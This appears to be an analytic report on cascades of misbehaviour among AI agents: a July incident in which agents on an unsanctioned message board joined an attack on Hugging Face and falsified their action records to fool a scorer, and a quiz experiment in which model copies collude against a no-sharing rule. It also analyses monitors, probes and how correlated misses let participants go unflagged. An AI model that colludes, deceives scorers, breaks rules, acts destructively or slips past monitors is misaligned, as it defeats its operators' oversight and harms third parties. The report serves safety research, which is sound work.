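Comparing the two models is difficult for the same reasons. In the main set of records, 122 of the 1,196 agents (about 10%) ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, while about 5% of the attackers did. Taken at face value, these figures imply that roughly 30% of the Sol agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 60% of those on the research model. Sol may have been less prone to join, but its agents may also have started at different times or had smaller budgets, and the published figures don't adjust for either.

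### A mailbox invented twice and then copied

The board's personal mailboxes are an example of better evidence of influence. Two agents invented them separately before another copied the idea. The first agent announced its mailbox at 21:13 UTC on 9 July and explained that the main list of messages had grown too long, but nobody ever posted in the mailbox.

The second agent had trouble with the same long list. It considered asking others to reply in a separate place, noted that this was not the existing practice, and decided to introduce it. Within minutes it tried to answer a colleague through the colleague's mailbox, found that the colleague didn't have one, and went back to the main board. The colleague used the second agent's mailbox about five hours later, and by 11 July that mailbox held 12 messages.

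Other mailboxes followed. One agent opened one of them seven minutes after it appeared, then made its own, which eventually held 124 entries. This is the earliest clear case of copying that Wijk and colleagues found. They could establish it because the agent's record shows what it looked at and what it concluded.

A list of mailboxes and their creation times would not have been enough to show that one agent copied another, because every agent that made a mailbox faced the same overcrowded board and could have been responding to that alone. Even the agent that did copy wanted a shorter list to read. The record shows that it learned from another agent, but it might otherwise have thought of the solution later on its own, as two agents already had.

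Something similar happened with a more serious practice, in which agents falsified the records of their own actions. At least three agents seem to have done this before one called GSTX announced its own method on 9 July, although the reconstructed times may be wrong. None of the earlier methods spread. GSTX posted code that others could reuse, and by the end of that day at least 30 agents had falsified something in their records. Even if many agents can invent a practice, few make it easy for others to adopt.

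### A quiz that copies could win only by sharing

The first agent called its place a mailbox, while the second agent and the later copier both used the word "inbox". The shared word may be weak evidence of copying, because copies of one model often choose the same words without any contact. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) built an experiment on this tendency.

In the game, copies of one model take a four-question quiz. Each question asks what share of workers in a US state have construction jobs, and the correct answers are random numbers, so no model can know them from training. Each copy's private notes hold two of the four answers, so in every round half the copies have the answer and the other half need it.

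The copies share a wiki but can't search it or list its pages, so a copy can read a page only by typing its exact title. In each round, every copy may write on one page and then read one page before it answers. The instructions forbid giving answers to others or using anyone else's. The copies are told that anyone taking the quiz can edit the wiki, but not that the others are copies of the same model.

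Two copies can therefore exchange an answer only if they independently choose the same title. Such a shared choice is called a Schelling point. For example, two strangers who have to meet in a city without a plan might both go to the main railway station at noon. In one game, two copies wrote the figure for Kansas under a title that restated the question. A third copy tried the same title, found the figure and used it. A fourth looked under "Kansas", found nothing and guessed.

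Each copy that needs an answer in a round has one chance to collude. It colludes if it reads the correct answer on a page where another copy wrote it and then submits that answer. The collusion rate is the share of chances that end in collusion, so it doesn't rise merely because a larger group has more chances.

### Why more copies collude more

In all five models that Tan and colleagues tested at every group size, the collusion rate was higher among 128 copies than among two.

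| Model | 2 copies | 16 copies | 128 copies | Forecast for 128 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 73% | 93% | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 58% | 87% | 75% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24% | 38% | 46% | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 22% | 42% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Average | 17% | 39% | 56% | |

The researchers based the forecasts on games with two copies. They measured which titles the copies chose, how often the copies posted answers or guesses, and how often they used an answer they found. The researchers then calculated what larger groups would do if every copy kept behaving the same way and chose independently.

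If nobody posts guesses, a copy's chance of finding the answer is 1 − (1 − q)^h, where h is the number of copies that have the answer and q is the chance that each of them has posted it under the title the copy reads. If q is 20%, the chance is 20% with one holder and 83% with eight. Copies that look under titles nobody else would use have no chance, however large the group grows. If half the copies are like this, the average chance rises from 10% with one holder to 42% with eight, and can never pass 50%.

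For groups of up to 16, the forecasts missed by a median of one or two percentage points. Peer pressure is therefore not needed to explain the growth in collusion at these sizes, since similar habits and more chances to meet account for nearly all of it. A copy still depends on another copy to find an answer, but it starts looking without being persuaded by one.

The forecasts started to fail at 32 copies, when four of the five models colluded more than predicted. At 64 and 128 copies, the median error was seven points. Something about being in a large group changed how the copies behaved.

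### Planting a page from a larger group

One possible cause was the precedent set by others' notes. Some copies needed an answer in the first round and had one to share in the second, so they had read a page before deciding whether to post. Among 64 copies of Gemma, these copies posted 38% of the time after reading a page with 16 to 31 notes from others, and 68% after reading one with 32 to 63. But each copy had chosen which page to read, and copies drawn to popular titles might have been more likely to post anyway. Shalizi and Thomas describe this difficulty.

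Tan and colleagues therefore ran games with only two Gemma copies and, before each game, filled the page the pair usually used with notes from a larger group. The model, the instructions and the number of copies stayed the same.

| Notes planted on the page | Share of copies that posted their answer |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Only the requests from a 64-copy game | 30% |
| Everything from a 32-copy game | 42% |
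| Only the answers from a 64-copy game | 46% |
| Everything from a 64-copy game | 63% |

With the full pages, the pairs posted at rates close to those of the groups the pages came from, which were 40% among 32 copies and 67% among 64. All three of the researchers' preregistered predictions held. The result is much stronger evidence of influence than the joining curve from July, because only the visible past behaviour of others had changed.

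The copies might have posted in return for help, since the planted answers included the one they had needed in the first round. To test this, the researchers kept the notes but changed the state they described, so that the answers were useless to the reader. The posting rate was 65% with these notes and 42% with the useful ones. Seeing others post seems to influence Gemma more than benefiting from their posts. The wording also had an effect, because when the same useful values appeared as bare numbers, the rate was 13%, slightly below the rate with an empty page.

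Precedent did not affect every model the same way. Copies of Qwen3-8B already posted about 80% of the time with nothing planted, and planted answers to the first question lowered this to 59%. Their collusion in large groups seems to have exceeded the forecast because larger groups left fewer copies alone on a page. In pairs, 23 of the 72 copies that had posted an answer and then seen only their own note gave up on the wiki, while none of the 28 that had seen another copy's note did. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the forecast had failed, and the copies had again chosen their own pages, so the evidence is weaker than for Gemma.

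The results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash show how easily a test for precedent can mislead. The researchers had decided in advance to count precedent as present if collusion exceeded the forecast mainly in the second and fourth rounds, and the results very narrowly met this criterion. But DeepSeek's copies posted less often in large groups, so other copies' posts had not encouraged them to share. The excess arose because copies preferred an answer that appeared in several notes, and larger groups produced more notes with the same answer.

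Telling Gemma's copies that the others were also copies increased collusion mainly in small groups. When the others were described as "copies of you" instead of "instances of the same agent", collusion was 18 points higher in groups of four and 11 points higher in groups of eight. In groups of 16 or more, the difference was at most five points.

### What the rule against sharing changed

The copies in these games were breaking an explicit rule. Tan and colleagues also removed the rule and compared the results for 14 models in groups of 16. Some of them were:

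| Model | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0.1% |

The figure for Qwen3-8B comes from a repeat run, so it differs slightly from the earlier figure. The rule reduced collusion in eight models, made no clear difference in four, and was followed by more collusion in Gemma and gpt-oss-120B. Forbidding an act may have suggested it to those two models, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

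More capable models did not collude more. With the rule in place they colluded somewhat less, although that trend depends on the four Claude models. Opus 4.6 could clearly coordinate, since without the rule its copies settled on one title and posted everything in their notes. In pairs, a ban on sharing was enough to stop the posting, but when the rule banned only the use of others' answers, the copies still posted 57% of the time.

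But the large groups used only open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Nobody has measured whether precedent would change how a stronger model behaves in a group of 128 copies if it obeys the rule in a group of 16.

### Why two models meet less often than one

Different models used different page titles. About half of Qwen3-8B's titles were a state's name followed by "construction occupation share", which Gemma never used. Gemma used "Construction Employment Share", with capitals, 76% of the time, compared with 3% for Qwen. The wiki treated the different titles as separate pages.

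If two copies choose titles independently, the chance that they match is 0.30 for two Qwen copies, 0.64 for two Gemma copies, and 0.054 for one of each. Write these as Q, G and M, and let x be Gemma's share of a mixed group. Two randomly chosen copies are both Qwen with probability (1 − x)², both Gemma with probability x², and one of each with probability 2x(1 − x). Their chance of matching is therefore:

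f(x) = (1 − x)²Q + 2x(1 − x)M + x²G

For comparison, the average of the two single-model groups, weighted by each model's share, is:

w(x) = (1 − x)Q + xG

Subtracting the first from the second leaves x(1 − x)Q + x(1 − x)G − 2x(1 − x)M, so:

gap = x(1 − x)D, where D = Q + G − 2M

D also equals the squared difference between the two models' rates of choosing each title, summed over all titles. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if the two rates are equal for every title. A mixed group therefore never matches more often than the weighted average.

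In an even mix, x is 0.5. The chance of a match is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.054 + 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.262. The weighted average is 0.47, which is 0.208 higher. The formula gives the same difference, since D is 0.832 and a quarter of that is 0.208.

Collusion fell by less than this, because a copy needs only one other copy to have posted the answer under its title. Groups of 4, 8 and 16 copies, split evenly between the two models, colluded 15, 11 and 6 points less than the weighted average. Each model's copies behaved much like a smaller group on their own. In the group with four copies of each model, the Qwen copies took 40% of their chances to collude, compared with 37% in a group of four Qwen copies. The Gemma copies took 50%, compared with 52% in a group of four Gemma copies.

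Comparison with the weighted average can make mixing look more protective than it is. The even mix of 16 colluded at 60%, compared with 73% for Gemma alone and 58% for Qwen3-8B alone. Replacing half the copies in an all-Gemma group with Qwen would have reduced collusion by 13 points, and replacing all of them would have reduced it by 15. Adding Gemma to an all-Qwen group would not have reduced collusion.

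### When a mix of models protects

Different habits keep agents on different models apart only while they have to guess where to meet. On the July board they didn't have to guess, because they could list its messages, and agents on both models used it. Tan and colleagues also found no general tendency for agents to trust text from their own model more. When different models rewrote the same planted answers, copies of gpt-oss-120B posted 63% of the time after reading Gemma's version, 47% after reading their own model's version and 39% with nothing planted. Once agents on different models can read each other's posts, mixing models may offer little of this sort of protection.

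The risk then depends on how readily each model starts or follows unsanctioned behaviour, and mixing models can increase it. In Granovetter's crowd, people differed in how many others had to act before they would join, and those with the lowest thresholds started the cascade. A second model can do the same in a population of agents that would rarely start one alone.

Vaid's cheating rates give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Without a precedent, gpt-4.1 cheated 9% of the time and gpt-5.6-luna 44%. After an accepted cheat, gpt-4.1 cheated 86% of the time. Suppose four agents work separately in a first round, every cheat is accepted, and all four see the results before a second round. If all four run on gpt-4.1, the chance that at least one cheats in the first round is 31%, and each agent's chance of cheating in the second is about 33%. If two of them run on gpt-5.6-luna instead, the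 chance of at least one cheat in the first round rises to 74%, and each gpt-4.1 agent's chance of cheating in the second doubles to about 66%.

The same mix is better for an operator who was using only gpt-5.6-luna, since four of those agents would produce a first cheat 90% of the time. A second model with high thresholds can also stop a cascade partway. For example, if 100 copies each join after seeing one participant, a single seed brings in all of them. If 50 of them instead need to see 60 participants, the cascade stops at 50.

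Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 almost never colluded in the quiz, with or without the rule. A few such refusers may do little to stop others from joining. In the earlier population with evenly spread thresholds, 2% seeds and a coupling strength of 1.2, everyone eventually joined. If refusers replace 10% of the agents, the other 90% still all join, but if they replace 20%, participation stops at about 31%. The outcome changes at about 15%, above which each early participant recruits fewer than one other agent on average.

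This protection works only if agents respond to the share of the population that has joined. An agent that needs only two participants, or one working cheat, to join will do so no matter how many refusers use the same board.

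## Monitoring, dissent and interruption

Besides choosing which models to mix, an operator can remove the seed agents that start a cascade, make other agents harder to recruit, weaken the links between agents, encourage some to object, or stop their runs. Most of these safeguards are far more effective before a cascade reaches its tipping point than afterwards.

### Before and after the tipping point

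In the earlier population, which has a coupling strength of 1 and thresholds spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.3, seeds recruit nobody if they make up 20% of agents but everyone if they make up 21%. Agents in the original model never leave once they join. In this version, they reconsider each round and drop out when the pressure falls below their threshold, and each agent that openly objects cancels the pressure from one participant. The table shows how much of each safeguard an operator would need when 21% of agents are seeds.

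| Safeguard | To stop the seeds recruiting anyone | To reverse the cascade once everyone has joined |
|---|---|---|
| Removing seeds | 1% of all agents | Removing every seed is not enough |
| Raising every threshold | By 0.01 | By more than 0.7 |
| Weakening every link | By 5% | By more than 70% |
| Turning agents into objectors | 1% of all agents | More than 35% of all agents |
| Stopping runs | 1% of all agents, if they are seeds | More than 70% of all agents |

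Removing the seeds late in the cascade fails because the recruits now keep one another active. With every seed gone, 79% of the original agents are still active, and no agent needs more than 30% of them to be active in order to continue. For the same reason, an operator that stops half the runs leaves enough participants to sustain the behaviour. Early and late removal differ so sharply because these agents have similar thresholds, and the difference would be smaller in a more varied population.

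Stopping every run ends the activity, but it doesn't remove what the agents have written or change the model they run on. After OpenAI erased the old message board, new agents built another within days.

Information that removes the reason for joining could also work late in a cascade, because its effect doesn't depend on how many others are taking part. If the July agents had learned that the scorer didn't inspect their records, many might have lost interest in Hugging Face. The operator would then have prevented an attack, but the agents could have submitted their improperly obtained flags and passed, which would have made the test worthless.

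### The chance that nobody is flagged

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Technical primer* (2026), defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A monitor, often another language model, reads this evidence and flags anything suspicious. A flag can trigger an automatic safeguard or human review.

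Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of flagging each participant, independently of the others. The chance that it flags none of n participants is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 participants and under 0.1% for 700. Even this weak monitor would almost certainly have flagged someone in a group as large as the one in the July attack.

If the monitor's misses are fully correlated, however, it flags either every participant or none, and the chance that it flags none stays at 99% no matter how many join. Misses on copies of one model are probably partly correlated, because the copies tend to do similar things in similar words. If 700 participants form ten groups, and the monitor catches or misses each group as a whole, the chance of no flag is 90%, the same as for ten independent participants. A second monitor that fails in different cases would then help more than showing the first one more copies.

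Even when misses are independent, the first flag may come late. If a monitor has a 1% chance of flagging each participant, its chance of flagging at least one passes 50% only at the 69th participant. The July board had 53 users after three hours, so such a monitor would have had a 41% chance of flagging at least one of them.

A more sensitive monitor would catch participants earlier but also flag more harmless agents. AISI repeatedly adjusted its monitor for cheating to reduce false alarms, and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

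### Signals that no single record shows

An operator can learn more from a weak monitor by looking at where the flags occur, because the total alone can be weak evidence of a cascade. Suppose 20,000 agents are running and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless agent in a thousand, or about 20 per test. If 700 agents join a cascade and the monitor flags 1% of them, the total rises to about 26. Without a cascade, the monitor would still flag at least 26 agents in about one test in nine.

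If the operator counts only the flags among 1,200 agents that write to the same folder, it should expect about one false alarm when there is no cascade. If 700 of those agents are participating in one, it should expect seven or eight flags. Without a cascade, seven or more flags would occur by chance only about once in 4,000 tests. This assumes that false alarms are independent, which may not be true for agents that are copies of one another.

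Some signals appear only across the whole population of agents. A folder that hundreds of unrelated agents suddenly start using is suspicious even if nobody can read the messages in it. In July, agents filled the store that held the board with about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million of these were messages or pieces of files. Wijk and colleagues sampled the rest and estimated that fewer than 5% of it looked like ordinary use.

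The three security alerts that pointed OpenAI towards the agents' activity all came from its infrastructure. According to OpenAI, the alert on 27 June concerned probing of the internal network, the one on 5 July followed the outage, and the one on 19 July concerned unusual requests to systems that manage identities and access. OpenAI's monitors for written reasoning weren't running on these tests, so the alerts don't show that infrastructure signals work better than reading the agents' reasoning.

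Sudden similarity in agents' behaviour is a weaker signal of coordination, because copies with the same broken task may act alike without any contact. Raghav cites research in which monitors caught more coordinated sabotage when they could see the messages between agents.

### How fast a response has to be

An alert helps only if someone acts on it before many more agents join. If participation doubles every hour, a cascade with 69 participants at the first flag will pass 700 about three hours and 20 minutes later. A monitor with a 10% chance of flagging each participant would probably raise its first flag by the seventh participant, which would give the operator about three more hours to respond.

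The July attack grew unevenly. On 11 July, participation began to rise steeply about 80 minutes after the first disclosure of data from a Hugging Face server. An operator that stopped the runs within an hour of that disclosure would have acted before the rise. During the busiest hour, a one-hour delay would have let at least 100 more agents join.

OpenAI shut down the tests on 20 July, 23 days after the alert of 27 June. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), describes several warnings that the company missed or didn't act on. A faster monitor would not have changed the decision on 27 June to let the run continue.

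Stopping the agents completely also took time. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the research model's family was shut down, but they later found another version in light use and stopped it on 29 July.

OpenAI could do this because it controlled every agent. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation loses this control when its agents share an environment with those of other organisations. One operator can then stop its own agents while the cascade continues among the others. They also warn that agents could overload human oversight faster than people can intervene.

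### Agents that feared a scorer more than people

Monitoring can also deter agents from joining if they expect to be caught and care about the consequences. Deterrence raises an agent's threshold, meaning the pressure needed to recruit it, as the risk of arrest does for people in Granovetter's riot example.

Wijk and colleagues searched all the July agents' records for reasoning about detection by humans. They found it only rarely, and even the clearest cases were weak. The agents often reasoned about automated security checks, but mainly as obstacles to their next step. When a check blocked an action, they looked for another route, and the investigators saw little sign of longer-term planning to escape notice.

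The automated scorer had far more influence. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions, and by looser criteria the share was closer to half. At least 96 records contained falsified results, all of which appeared to be small tests. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that discussed altering their records always wanted to fool the scorer and never mentioned a human reader.

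Fear of the scorer stopped many agents from submitting improperly obtained flags, and some warned newcomers not to look at their own flags. But the same fear pushed them towards deceiving the scorer rather than giving up.

*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios) reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage. Using surveillance as a deterrent can make a group of agents more dangerous if they are still trying to pass and have no acceptable way to stop. It would probably work better if agents could also report a broken task without penalty.

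The difference between scorers and people may come from training, where automated scorers decide what succeeds and people seldom step in. The investigators did not test this explanation. Agents may also have considered being detected by people without writing it down, and the AI agents that searched the records may have missed some cases.

### Why no agent told a human

Wijk and colleagues also searched for agents that considered reporting other agents' hacking or cheating to a human. The search returned ten possible cases among about 1,300 records, of which between three and six were real. None of those agents contacted anyone.

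The agents had different reasons for not reporting what they found. One noticed exposed credentials and considered reporting them, then decided this was not its task. Another recognised a serious breach but saw no way to report it, reasoning, "We can notify? No user." Agents that made such remarks did not look for a way to report. Some took their concerns to the message board as if it were a suitable authority. One that found a private key in a log posted a call for urgent containment, which reached other agents but no human.

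An operator could address each reason by instructing agents to report, giving them a tool to do so, and stating that other agents have no authority to approve exceptions. Nobody has shown that these changes would have been enough in July. Agents might have ignored the tool for the same reason they ignored their own view that the attack was outside their task.

Unlike an objection on the board, a report doesn't have to persuade any other agent to be effective. In the earlier experiment on conformity, one dissenter seldom changed a group even though most members privately agreed. A single report to someone who can stop the runs could end the whole activity. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 0.25% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. No agent reported in July, which suggests that the true chance of reporting was very low, that copies shared the same reluctance,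 or both.

A reporting channel would produce its own false alarms. Agents that misunderstand a permitted action may report it, and if they are copies of one another, hundreds may make the same mistake at once. The operator should count those reports as little more than one piece of evidence. An outsider who can message the agents might also try to provoke false reports to stop legitimate work.

Agents that want to stop others but can't reach a human may act on their own, as some did destructively in July. Their aim may have been good, but an operator can't safely rely on agents to sabotage each other whenever they see something wrong.

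### Refusals and vetoes

A refusal restrains other agents only if they can see it, and its effect depends on the model. In the earlier cheating experiment, an honest peer reduced cheating by DeepSeek agents but made little difference to models that almost always cheated. Agents that respond to objections are easiest to protect early, when few others have joined and a few refusals can still offset their influence.

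The July agents developed words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP but used them mainly to manage shared work. When the agent responsible for a shared file went silent, a teammate looked at how others had handled a similar delay and announced a countdown. Nobody vetoed its plan, so it replaced the file, and the file's owner later thanked it. Another agent wanted to post a veto because someone had overwritten its work. These agents used the procedures to make unsanctioned projects run smoothly, so having a veto is weak evidence that a group will behave safely. Even the veto on emailing a dataset owner blocked only that tactic.

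It also matters whether agents treat silence as consent. The agent that gave others about 40 seconds to object did so. Suppose each of 1,200 agents checks the board once an hour at a random time. About 13 would check it in any 40 seconds, and if each had a 1% chance of objecting, the proposal would go ahead 87% of the time. An agent that treated silence as refusal would have waited. An operator could go further by requiring approval from a human or from an agent that doesn't share the group's task.

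### Catching a recruit just before it acts

The model's internal activity may give a warning before a recruited agent writes anything. Raghav tested this in the experiment where a peer repeatedly asks an agent for a secret. A probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity) read Qwen3-32B's internal state just before each output to predict whether that output would contain the secret.

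Raghav set the probe's alarm to go off for 5% of outputs when the peer asked only about ordinary work. In new episodes, the probe caught 31 of the 38 outputs that revealed the secret (82%) and flagged 5.5% of outputs in episodes where the agent refused throughout. A text monitor with no training for this task caught 10 of the 38 (26%) at a similar rate of false alarms. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, a probe that read the agent's private reasoning caught 14 of 26.

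Most of this advantage came from training. A simple classifier trained on the same examples, using the words in the agent's latest incoming message, ranked a leaking output above a harmless one 96% of the time, compared with 98% for the probe. An operator without access to a model's internals could therefore get much of the benefit from a text classifier.

The probe can detect a leak as it happens but gives little advance warning. In the episodes Raghav used for development, it ranked the leaking output correctly 96% of the time, but only 75% when it had to predict the leak one output earlier. When predicting whether an episode would ever end in a leak, it was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

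A late warning could still break a chain of recruitment if the operator holds the output before other agents see it. If each participant would recruit R others and the operator blocks 82% of the recruiting messages, each participant recruits only 0.18R others. The chain dies out when that number is below one, which means R must be below about 5.5. This is an extrapolation, because Raghav tested one peer at a time and did not test recruits that recruit others. The calculation also fails if the probe misses the most influential agents.

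How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after a flag. Only 24% of flagged outputs were real leaks, which may be acceptable if each flag sends one output to a reviewer, but not if it stops the agent. The typical refusing episode had 23 outputs. If each output had an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, false alarms would stop 69% of such episodes. In practice, 59% had at least one flag, because the flags tended to cluster.

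Raghav also chose a stricter threshold, which would stop only about one refusing episode in 20 and caught 26% of the leaking episodes. If stopping an agent at that point prevented all its recruiting, the operator could contain a cascade only if R were below about 1.35. Requiring a second text monitor to agree didn't help, since the best pairing caught 9 of the 38 leaking episodes and the probe alone caught 10.

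The probe mostly detects that a disclosure is coming, whether or not it is permitted. When the agent had just read the secret, 97% to 100% of disclosures set off the alarm, including permitted ones. Further from that moment, the alarm went off for 61% of forbidden disclosures and 33% of permitted ones. In real teams, where agents pass on credentials and data for good reasons, many alarms would interrupt permitted work.

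### When written reasoning tells less

Much of what investigators know about the July agents comes from reasoning that the agents wrote out in plain terms. Future investigators may have less of this kind of reasoning to read. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some were weakening faster than the team had expected.

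Models can now do more without writing out their steps. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. The tests don't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

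In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI similarly expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable, although it calls its measures imperfect.

If one copy of a model can decide to join without writing down why, so can the others. A monitor's misses would then be more correlated across copies, and reading 700 uninformative records may be little better than reading one. Traffic between agents and any new shared places would still be visible, because agents can't recruit each other without some form of contact.

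### What OpenAI changed, and what it costs

Some of OpenAI's changes aim to prevent seeds. The company is training agents to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken, and grading them on how they complete a task as well as whether they do. Other changes aim to raise thresholds by teaching agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their permissions even when peers are persuasive. OpenAI has also isolated sandboxes more strictly and removed from its research sandboxes the package repository that held the board, to weaken links.

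OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For models more capable than Sol, the requirement covers all tool use. Staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something concerning. For the most severe alerts, they must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The behaviours OpenAI plans to escalate include unauthorised coordination between agents. OpenAI is also building tools to halt tests across the company and to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

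The burden of proof has therefore reversed since 27 June, when responders let the run continue. This change may matter more than the monitor's speed. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been before any agent posted the Hugging Face credentials on the board. But OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the result is a poor guide to how well the monitor would catch a different incident.

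Cotra told Axios that relying only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motivations will keep looking for gaps. Changing the agents' motivations would hold up better if it works, but OpenAI hasn't yet shown that its new training changes how agents behave in a large group.

In response, OpenAI also paused a major stage of training for its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. The company reported significant costs and delays to its research.

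The new pause rule will add false alarms. Suppose a company runs 50,000 agents a day and its monitor issues a severe alert for one harmless agent in 10,000. Staff would receive five false alerts a day. If they cleared four within 30 minutes, they would still pause one legitimate experiment every day.

Safeguards against recruitment can also reduce useful cooperation, a conflict between coordination and safety that Harris and Topaz described. OpenAI doesn't regard communication between agents as a problem in itself and still deploys agents that work together. An agent that learns to distrust its peers too broadly may reject sound corrections as well as bad requests. In July, peers warned against dangerous experiments and vetoed emailing a stranger, using the same unauthorised board that carried the calls to join.
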